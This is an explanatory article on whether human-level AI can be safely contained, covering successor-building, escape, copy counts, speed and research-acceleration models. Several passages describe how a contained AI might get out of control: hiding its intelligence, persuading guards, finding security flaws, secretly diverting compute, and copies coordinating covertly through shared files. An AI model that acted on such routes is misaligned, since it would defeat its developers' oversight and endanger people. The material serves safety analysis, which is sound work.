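# Can human-level AI be contained if it cannot build a successor or escape?

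## What the claim says and where it comes from

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system on hardware that its developer controls and limiting its means of affecting the outside world. It is meant to limit the harm from misaligned AI, which has goals that conflict with what its developers intend. Even people who design elaborate containment schemes doubt that any scheme would hold superhuman AI, whose quality of thinking would be much better than that of the best humans. But some of them argue that containment could hold human-level AI, which is about as capable as top human experts at most intellectual work, though it might think faster than people and run in many copies. If they are right, developers could use human-level AI, including to help make later AI safe, before they know whether its goals are the right ones.

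The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's ability stays near human level.
2. The system cannot produce a successor, meaning a more capable AI that it designs or trains, or substantially helps people to build.
3. The system cannot escape, that is, come to run on computers that its developer does not control.
4. The developer limits what the system can reach, such as the internet, people, training systems and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run).
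5. Therefore people can draw much useful work from the system at bounded risk, even if it is misaligned.

The claim is that any damage a contained system did would be "bounded", meaning that people could recover from it. Such a system could still write faulty code or give bad advice.

The premises depend on each other, so if one fails, the others can fail too. The ceiling in premise 1 would not apply to a successor. An escaped system would be free of the limits in premise 4 and could look for the computing power to train something stronger. The four premises also don't establish that the system is useful, since a computer that nobody consults satisfies all of them. The conclusion further requires that a system this restricted can do useful work, and that people will settle for it when they could build a stronger one.

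Much of the disagreement comes from two kinds of assumption. An access assumption is about what the contained AI can reach. A scaling assumption is that greater ability needs much more compute or time, so an AI cannot gain it quickly or in secret. Whether a scaling assumption holds depends partly on the AI's speed advantage, which is how many times faster than a human it completes the same thinking. An AI with a speed advantage of 120 does ten years of human thinking in one month.

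### Four meanings of "cannot build a successor"

Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "cannot" may mean that the AI lacks the skill, resources or motive to build a successor, or that people prevent it. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong and an early statement of the claim, lists three things an AI needs to improve itself: the ability to modify its own code; resources such as time, data and hardware; and enough intelligence to choose modifications that work. The post says developers can restrict the first two directly. Later writers asked whether the AI would want to improve itself at all.

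Lack of skill is the most natural reading today and probably the least durable. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". It said the gap was in judgement, because its models could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but were still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue, although they were improving at that too. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This reading also fits poorly with premise 1, which describes an AI that matches top experts at most intellectual work. AI research is intellectual work, and top experts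 do build better AI systems, in large teams and with a great deal of hardware. An AI might match them in other fields and lag in this one, but the ceiling in premise 1 gives no reason to expect that.

Lack of resources fits better with premise 1, because it does not require the AI to be bad at anything. Training a leading model takes a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic lists chip production, energy and the expansion of power grids among the things that might limit progress more than intelligence does. A cheaper training method or a large number of hacked machines would lower this barrier. More ordinarily, the developer removes it by supplying the hardware, since an AI company already owns the equipment a successor requires and bought it to train new models.

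What if the AI has both the skill and the hardware, and declines? Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turned the usual case for AI risk around. People have reason to fear a more capable AI because they do not know how to give it the right goals, and because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself. An AI that considers building something more capable than itself is in the same position. Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and copies its goal into a stronger AI. If the goal gives each system credit only for the clips that it produces itself, the first AI has created a competitor that does better by eliminating it. (Salib allows that "fear" may be a metaphor here; the argument needs only AIs that act as if they feared.)

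Salib argues that whether AIs would hold back from improving themselves depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving themselves, seeing the danger in doing so, and giving the improved version the right goals. Roughly human-level intelligence seems enough to see the danger, but giving an AI the right goals remains hard even for humans. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

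A single exception can defeat this barrier. In the comments on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), faul_sname imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor and the last, which does not care or has misjudged the risk, builds it. faul_sname also doubted that the agents of 2025 would even consider the matter, since an agent told to speed up a piece of chip code is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will one day train a rival. Salib addresses the problem of exceptions by suggesting that AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, citing work in algorithmic game theory. But he accepts that humans might build dangerous superhuman AI without any help from AIs, which cooperation among AIs would not prevent.

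Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view of AIs' motives. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. The reluctance Salib describes would be doubtful reassurance in a misaligned system, because an AI with reason not to build its own replacement also has reason to stop its developers from building one. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a more cooperative version, in which AIs decline such work for the reasons that humans should, but it gives no assurance that a misaligned AI would do so.

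On the remaining reading, human decisions are the barrier. Developers can keep the AI away from training systems, watch for attempts, and choose not to train anything stronger. This barrier does not depend on the AI being weak, and it lasts as long as people maintain it. They may change their minds, or a competitor may never have agreed. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows pressure both for and against such restraint. The company said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported, and in the same document it described handing a growing share of its AI development to its own models.

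That last fact also makes the definition of recursive self-improvement important. The term generally means a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Anthropic uses it only for fully autonomous systems. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it "very inclusively", for cases in which humans still do almost all of the work as well as those in which AI does most of it. Premise 2 was still true of Anthropic's models in June 2026 under Anthropic's definition, but under Forethought's the loop had begun. Under Forethought's definition, a defender of the claim must therefore argue that a contained system would help people less than current systems already do.

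### From self-improvement to human-level danger

The claim began as a response to an older worry. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew this worry as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of events produce an accident. In their model, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it gives rise to a series of more intelligent AIs. The last of these gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. One is that containment fails,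 and Barrett and Baum define containment broadly, to include anything that stops the seed AI from starting to improve itself.

The containment claim relies on that structure. If the loop is blocked, the disaster at the end of it does not follow. The same reasoning appeared earlier in the 2014 LessWrong post, which forecast that it would be several years before any AI could improve itself explosively. During that time, a large, well-funded project would build a series of weaker systems and learn from them under tight security. Because first prototypes are usually slow and fragile, the post compares the first general AI to the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than to Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. But Barrett and Baum's tree covers only catastrophes that pass through self-improvement, so blocking that route is enough only if no other route leads to catastrophe.

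In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Rob Bensinger argued that AI could become dangerous without first improving itself. They were answering critics who thought that MIRI had spent too long on self-improvement. They said that around 2008 the self-improvement argument was used to rebut people who thought that AI would never go far beyond humans, or that it would leave growth rates much as they were. In their account, the argument showed that a sufficiently smart AI would end up far above us, but did not imply that self-improvement must come before the danger. An AI with a complicated and messy mind, they wrote, might work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood itself well enough to make itself smarter. They still thought it plausible that self-improvement would matter early. One commenter disputed the history, noting that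 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had itself intended to build a seed AI. The objection is fair as history, but it does not weaken the argument about danger.

Their example does not settle the case of human-level AI, because no human expert has worked out nanotechnology of that kind, and an AI that did might well be above the ceiling in premise 1. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a LessWrong post from August 2022, considers the human-level case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a human's.) The post assumes that adding data and compute increases intelligence only slowly, and that explosive self-improvement remains impossible for a while. It contrasts the view that roughly human-level AI is a "relatively safe" source of data for researchers working on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, with the view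 that such AI is deadly.

To decide between them, the post considers a colony of "ems", human minds running as software. The ems would have identical values, which might make them extraordinarily good at coordinating. They could try drugs and brain surgery on copies of themselves, and the post cites Yudkowsky as thinking that ems of genius level could "very likely" reach explosive self-improvement this way. Even without self-improvement, they could run many fast virtual laboratories to work on dangerous technology. The post tentatively concludes that such AI could kill everyone if it took over its servers and had enough compute to run many fast copies. Running those copies might take much less compute than training a smarter successor. If so, a scaling assumption that supports premise 2 gives little support to premise 3, and a single escape could be fatal even if no successor is possible.

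The post presents this as a guess and doesn't estimate how many copies would be needed or how fast they would have to run. One commenter objected that the scenario isn't really about human-level AI, because a vast population of fast, perfectly coordinated minds is already a superintelligence. The commenter added that computers might for some decades run a human-level mind fifty times slower than a person. Another commenter noted that hardly any capable and charismatic person has ever patiently tried to wipe out all of humanity, so history provides little evidence of how far one would get.

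### Turchin's threshold and rationed use

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin (2021) suggests that AI might have a safe operating threshold, at which it is useful but cannot break its containment from the inside. He compares this to a nuclear power plant, which runs a chain reaction continuously and keeps it at a steady level. He puts the safe level at around that of ten humans working together and judges anything above a thousand unsafe. He calls the figure of ten a "rather intuitive bet", based on how many people a boss typically controls in a small organisation. Joe Carlsmith similarly writes of a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly help with safety but cannot disempower humanity, and *Bounded AI might be viable* conjectures a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities from which people could safely draw the key benefits of superintelligence.

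Turchin's second control is to ration use. Each use, which he calls an "AI-tick", carries some chance of catastrophe. If that chance is *p* and people use the system *n* times, the chance of no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 1,000, it is about 90%. So it might be worth asking a few hard questions of an AI that is too dangerous to leave running.

By the same formula, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million uses is practically nil, and restoring it to 90% would require the risk per use to fall to about one in ten million. The formula also assumes that every use is independent and carries the same risk. That assumption fails for a misaligned AI that waits for a good opportunity, since 999 harmless answers would be weak evidence that the thousandth will be harmless. Turchin also recognises that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless",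 fit only for some abstract mathematics, which is a problem for premise 4.

### Which premise each side disputes

Yudkowsky expects no natural stop at human ability in general AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he notes that the program AlphaZero passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. MIRI's *The Problem* also expects no natural stop. This argument counts against a ceiling set by the technology, but less against one that people impose on purpose. Yudkowsky objects that an AI kept under an imposed ceiling would not be useful enough. He grants that an AI can be weak enough to be "passively safe", but denies that any such AI could stop every other developer from building a dangerous one, the one task he considers necessary.

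Soares and Bensinger dispute that premise 2 leads to safety, and *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* bases its whole case on premise 3. Salib defends premise 2 by appealing to the AI's motives, but does not count on people to hold back. Some optimists deliberately abandon premise 2. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-competitive AIs might first build a slightly more capable successor "that can still be trusted". That plan requires AIs whose goals are already good enough for them to be trusted with the job, which the containment claim was meant to make unnecessary.

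## What speed and many copies add to human-level ability

Premise 1 limits the quality of a system's thinking, but not its speed or the number of copies. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats these as separate ways of exceeding humans. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Superhuman AI corresponds only to quality superintelligence, so a human-level system could be a speed or collective superintelligence without breaking premise 1.

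Whether such a workforce is "not superhuman" in a way that matters for safety depends on how many copies there are and how fast they work. Ten thousand expert copies working at human pace would resemble a big research institute. Three hundred million would outnumber the United States workforce. Breadth matters too. An AI that matches top experts at most intellectual work has mastered nearly every field, while a top human expert has mastered one or perhaps two. The AI's copies can also change jobs without retraining.

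### How many copies could run

Training an AI system takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has the hardware for a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated the number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. His sum is:

copy-years = training compute ÷ (compute per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His inputs came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain, and they are for a system that arrives around 2036.

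The training figure is far too high for models ten years before that date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) estimates from outside the companies that the largest model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train and has 1.3 trillion active weights, the weights it uses for each token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word). Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token. A commenter on Nesov's post, citing the *AI 2027* forecast, puts the human pace at about 13 tokens a second. One copy at that pace therefore needs 3.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about a third of Karnofsky's figure.

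| Inputs | Training compute (operations) | To run one copy (operations per second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Nesov, for 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 million |
| Nesov, for 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 million |

Between Nesov's models of 2026 and 2028, training compute rises fifteenfold, but the number of copy-years rises only about two and a half times because the larger model also takes more compute to run. The number of copies depends on how much text a model learns from. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running does, so the compute used to train a model is enough for it to write roughly three times as many tokens as it read in training. Today's models read far more than any person could in a lifetime. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need less text, so by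 this formula its developer could run fewer copies.

But one training run is a poor measure of the hardware a developer can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that 480,000 such chips performed about 10²⁵ operations a day in ordinary service. At that rate, OpenAI's total computing power could run about 12 million copies of Nesov's 2026 model at human pace, ten times what the training-run formula gives. Each copy would also work nights and weekends, completing nearly five human working years per calendar year.

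However, a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI equates a person's eight-hour workday with about 240,000 tokens, or 30,000 an hour. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. If that ratio still held, the 12 million copies would do the work of between 400,000 and 4 million people. Epoch averaged several such methods in its estimate for OpenAI in October 2025, which was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate counted only tasks that AI could already do.

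Long projects further reduce the number of copies that can run, because each copy has to keep the history of its work in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text all the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, could produce with a large open model. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, and 500 million when each request carried 128,000 tokens of earlier material. At 13 tokens a second per copy, that is 1.5 billion copies with short requests or 38 million with long ones.

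These figures put a single developer well below the "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a passage quoted in the essay *Counting AGIs*. They also include AI workers that are not yet at human level on every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tested six models on its own real work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Even so, 400,000 is far more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch believes the frontier AI companies employ in total.

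Karnofsky concluded that a hostile population of AIs with human-like skills, about as large as humanity or larger, is a "civilization-level problem". No developer could run that many today, but the gap may close soon. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold each year. At that rate, 4 million AI workers would become 300 million in about three and a half years. A containment plan that relies on there being few AI workers therefore needs someone to limit their number, even when customers want more work done.

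### How fast each copy thinks

Nesov's estimates assume that the largest models write 60 to 80 tokens a second for each request. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports a measured speed of 78.1 tokens a second for the flagship model of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *AI 2027* estimates the human pace at 13 tokens a second, while Epoch AI estimates about 8, based on thinking at 380 words a minute. Current models are therefore roughly five to nine times as fast as humans, token for token.

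The speed advantage shrinks when measured by time per task, and it can vanish. At 70 tokens a second, a model that writes 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work takes 24 minutes, and one that writes a million takes four hours. Newer models may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did, but the best results still tend to come from letting a model think for longer. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top intelligence scores, mostly at their highest effort settings. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have the shortest times per task, 0.6 and 1.1 minutes, on low effort.

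One reply to worries about speed is that the first human-level systems might run slowly. Given these measurements, the fiftyfold slowdown that a LessWrong commenter suggested in 2022 looks very unlikely, but a milder one is plausible. A developer might first reach human level by using an enormous amount of compute on each task, which would make the system slow and its copies few. That would give people some time to study it, but probably not much. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Lower cost does not always mean higher speed, but it does mean more copies on the same chips.

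A developer could try to limit the AI's speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed capping an AI's hardware at the number of operations per second that a human brain performs, but nobody knows this number well. They cite an upper estimate from Bostrom of 10¹⁷. Under that cap, Nesov's 2026 model would have enough compute to write about 38,000 tokens a second, the output of some 3,000 people thinking at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also judged more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because an AI with that much could keep a copy of Wikipedia permanently available, but the weights of Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's Blackwell estimate, fill 500 gigabytes. A limit on tokens per second would be easier to set and check than one based on the brain. However, Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI with limited hardware could match humans in speed and still be superintelligent in quality.

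### When fast thinking has to wait

Most projects involve some waiting, whether for an experiment to finish, a part to arrive or a person to answer. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If thinking makes up a share *p* of a project and an AI does that part *s* times faster, then the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose 80% of a project's time is spent thinking and 20% waiting for experiments. Thinking 50 times faster cuts the 80% to 1.6% of the original time. The waiting still takes 20%, so the project takes 21.6% of the original time, which is about 4.6 times faster. Faster thinking alone can't make the project more than 5 times faster.

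| Speed advantage | Half thinking | 80% thinking | 99% thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 91 |
| No limit | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The law treats waiting time as fixed, so in some cases it underestimates what AI can do. With enough equipment, many copies can run experiments side by side. Extra thinking can also replace some experiments by identifying the few that would be most informative. Neither approach helps when each experiment depends on the result of the last and takes a fixed time, as when cells have to grow.

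For safety, the columns of the table matter more than the rows. Developing a drug or a new weapon involves a lot of waiting for physical processes, so speed adds little after the first few multiples. Searching software for security flaws is almost entirely thinking, and the copies can test their guesses on the same machine. The ways a contained system might escape are therefore among the activities that speed helps most. Persuading a guard is an exception, because the guard reads and answers at human pace.

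Containment also adds delays. If a person has to approve every step, the developer has in effect chosen a small *p*, and most of the speed advantage disappears, along with much of the economic benefit. The investor Tunguz, writing about figures that OpenAI published on its own research, noted that a fortyfold rise in spending on compute had bought three times the work-hours. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, mainly because the models needed help. A developer who wanted human checks for safety would have to keep paying for them after the models stopped needing help, and the cost would rise as the models got faster.

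### Half a billion years in three days

The best-known argument that speed could defeat containment comes from a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is set in a world where the average human IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, timed so that the flickers line up only when seen from Earth. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when it has transmitted about four million bits. Ten years later it resumes with another block of the same size.

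Scientists work out that each block is a picture of a universe with five spatial dimensions, projected onto a flat grid. By the third picture they have a fair theory of its physics. Thousands of years later they see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word for "rock". They realise that their world is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures are not very bright. Humanity hides its intelligence, learns the aliens' psychology and persuades them to grant Internet access. It then breaks into their servers, solves their version of protein folding and pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail, which hold the first stage of a set of self-assembling machines. From the first conversation to the end, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

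The humans stand for a contained AI and the aliens for its developers. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that people greatly underestimate how much a mind can infer from little evidence when it has time to think. He meant it as a lower bound, because if a civilisation of bright humans could do this, a superintelligence could do it more easily. The argument is reasonable for superhuman AI but has weaknesses when applied to human-level AI.

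Fitting half a billion years of thinking into three days requires a speed advantage of about 60 billion times. At the measured advantage of nine times, three days allow less than a month of thinking, and at 120 times they allow about a year. The story also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because its humans are cleverer than its readers, and Yudkowsky says the aliens "weren't very smart" even apart from their slowness. In Bostrom's terms, the humans have all three kinds of superiority.

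Running many copies can make up for some of the missing speed. For most of the story, nine people at a time keep watch, which comes to 4.5 billion years of individual work. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would do as much in fifteen years at human pace. But each discovery in the story depends on the one before, so dividing the work among more minds would not shorten it in proportion. The humans also need access to the outside world. The aliens connect them to the Internet, and outside laboratories then make what they order by mail. Without the connection and the laboratories, the humans could not have acted on anything they worked out in half a billion years.

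The story's account of psychology has held up best. The humans in Yudkowsky's story had to work out how alien minds worked from a few pictures. Present-day AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone contains them, so they start with the kind of knowledge about their keepers that those humans took ages to acquire.

### Learning without contact with the world

One of the first commenters on *That Alien Message* objected that the humans could read the signal only because they had a rich world of their own to live in. The commenter wrote that Einstein, uploaded to a fast computer and shown one frame every ten years, would "just go mad and die". Another doubted that anyone could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many species might have produced the same video. Training on human text partly answers both objections, but it is still unclear whether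 a fast mind can learn things that the text does not contain.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the economy, could not quickly become superhuman at most practical skills. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he says, and for most tasks they have nothing to practise on. The training data contains descriptions of the task and advice about it, but no record of anyone doing it. Learning to run a company this way is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

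Reed considers two ways around this. One is to learn more from each example, which does not help when there are no examples. The other is to simulate the missing experience. But a system that has not mastered a skill cannot easily tell whether its simulation is right or whether it is improving. Reed cites a finding on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader had passed. He adds, with less confidence, that some information does not exist until people act. What customers will pay for a new product is an example, since their preferences show only in their choices. An isolated system would therefore raise its scores on internal tests without gaining the abilities that the tests were supposed to measure. (Goodhart's law, from which the essay takes its title, says that a measure stops being a good one once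 it becomes a target.)

Reed warns that some of his claims are bombastic and invites readers to discount them as wishful thinking, but his central point is sound for skills that depend on feedback from people or markets. It supports the case for containment by giving a reason to think that a system kept in a data centre would stay near human level in those skills for longer than its speed suggests. Epoch AI describes how millions of deployed copies could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do by learning from their work and sharing the results. Isolated copies would not get that experience.

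Reed's argument is less reassuring about programming, mathematics and computer security, where a system can produce its own problems and check its own answers without outside contact. A contained AI could fall behind in salesmanship and diplomacy while quickly getting better at finding security flaws in the software around it. The argument also applies only to what the system learns after containment begins, and an AI that already matches top experts has whatever practical skill that requires.

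### Shared errors and easy coordination

A million copies of one expert are not the same as a million experts. People with different training make different mistakes, and groups do well partly because those mistakes cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. For averaging out errors, *n* copies are then worth

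*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. If *r* were 0.2, a million copies would be worth five independent judges, and so would a billion. The true value surely varies with the task, and developers can lower it by giving copies different instructions or different material to read.

The effect is weaker where answers are easy to check. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, then 100,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, and a check will identify it. But if all the copies share a blind spot that hides the solution, every attempt will fail. Extra copies therefore help most with checkable problems that the model sometimes solves. They add much less to judgement about unfamiliar situations, including whether a plan to overpower humanity would work.

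The similarity that produces shared errors also makes coordination easier. Human conspiracies are fragile because any member may talk. If each of 1,000 conspirators independently has a 1% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If the 1,000 are exact copies that all decide the same way, the chance is 99%. Actual copies would fall between these cases, because each sees different conversations and documents and its output is partly random. They would still be much closer to unanimity than any group of people. Yudkowsky made the same assumption in his story, where the nine who keep watch are clones, "known to work well together".

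Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate and asks what would follow. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He argues that AIs belonging to many different companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they sided with one another against people. He also doubts that minor incidents would give enough warning. In a revolution, people mostly avoid isolated and hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together, and AIs could do the same.

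In his scenario, the AIs work throughout the economy, email each other and recruit human allies, which is much more than the containment claim allows. Contained copies would have fewer channels, though a large project has to let its workers share files and results, and these can carry messages. Copies with the same goals may not need many messages, because each can predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Shared blind spots matter most here, because if all the copies have misjudged their chances in the same way, none is likely to notice before they act.

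## What a contained system would need to build a better successor

The scaling assumption is that greater ability takes too much compute or time to gain quickly or in secret. It looks sound for a successor trained from scratch with today's methods. Nesov estimates the largest training run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for chips in ordinary service, all the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about five weeks to perform that many operations, leaving none for customers. A system that secretly diverted 1% of the hardware would take about ten years.

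Better training methods would shorten the ten years. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would reduce them to one year, and one that needed a hundredth would reduce them to about five weeks. The scaling assumption therefore depends on how quickly a contained system could improve training methods, and on what resources it would need to improve them.

### Ideas, experiments, data and compute

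Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish five inputs to a better model: research labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, data, and compute for training. A contained human-level system can supply research labour around the clock, and its developer already provides the chips it runs on. It lacks data and the compute for experiments and training unless the developer provides those too.

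Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. A developer that keeps a contained system off its training machines therefore denies it most of the computing hardware its own researchers use.

It is harder to judge whether a contained system could get the data it would need. It could write text and check its own programs and proofs, but it could not collect data from customers or laboratories. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the recent improvement in AI software, and notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

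All of these shortages disappear if the developer asks the system to do AI research, because that research is useful only if the developer provides experiments, data and training runs.

### When research speeds itself up

Economists have a standard model of research in which progress depends on effort but ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

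d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

If people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers, so growth slows as *A* rises unless the developer keeps hiring. But if AI does the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. In the simplest case *R* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is how many times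 software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the last. Raising *β* to 0.75 lowers *r* to 0.8, and each doubling then takes about 11% longer. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post from the time of GPT-4, makes the same point with a manufacturer that spends $5 million on a process that saves it $300,000 a year, which pays off, but too slowly to finance an explosion.

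A value below 1 does not rule out a successor, though. When AI takes over research, the number of researchers may jump at once, and progress can be fast for some time before it slows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats this initial speed-up separately from the returns. Premise 2 can fail after a single round of improvement, so the case for containment needs more than evidence that progress would eventually slow.

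### Adding compute to the model

The model above lets thinking substitute for everything else. To allow for experiments, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a formula that economists apply to workers and machines:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight *α* is 0.5 if compute and labour matter equally. *ρ* describes how well one can replace the other, and economists call 1/(1 − *ρ*) the elasticity of substitution. When *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements, and extra labour helps less and less if compute stays fixed.

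If *ρ* = −0.4, the elasticity is about 0.71, close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, *L*^*ρ* is 100^(−0.4), or 0.158. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.158 = 0.579, and raising it to the power −2.5 gives 3.9, so 100 times as many researchers would make progress 3.9 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the second term in the bracket falls to zero and the pace reaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's.

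| *ρ* | Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

These are multiples of the pace a developer reaches with all of its experimental compute. A contained system working in secret would have much less. If it had 1% of the compute and *ρ* were −0.4, even unlimited labour would give it at most 5.7% of the developer's present pace. At −0.2 the limit would be 32%. But at 0, a hundred times the labour would make up for having a hundredth of the compute. Whether a developer can rely on limiting the system's hardware therefore depends on the value of *ρ*.

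Forethought thinks the most likely range for AI research is −0.2 to 0, which is more favourable to fast progress than most estimates from the wider economy. One reason for the difference is that those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a population of AI researchers could change it by a factor of many thousands. Another is that they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher improved from the level of a typical employee to that of the best. Human-level AI, as defined in premise 1, would already provide that improvement.

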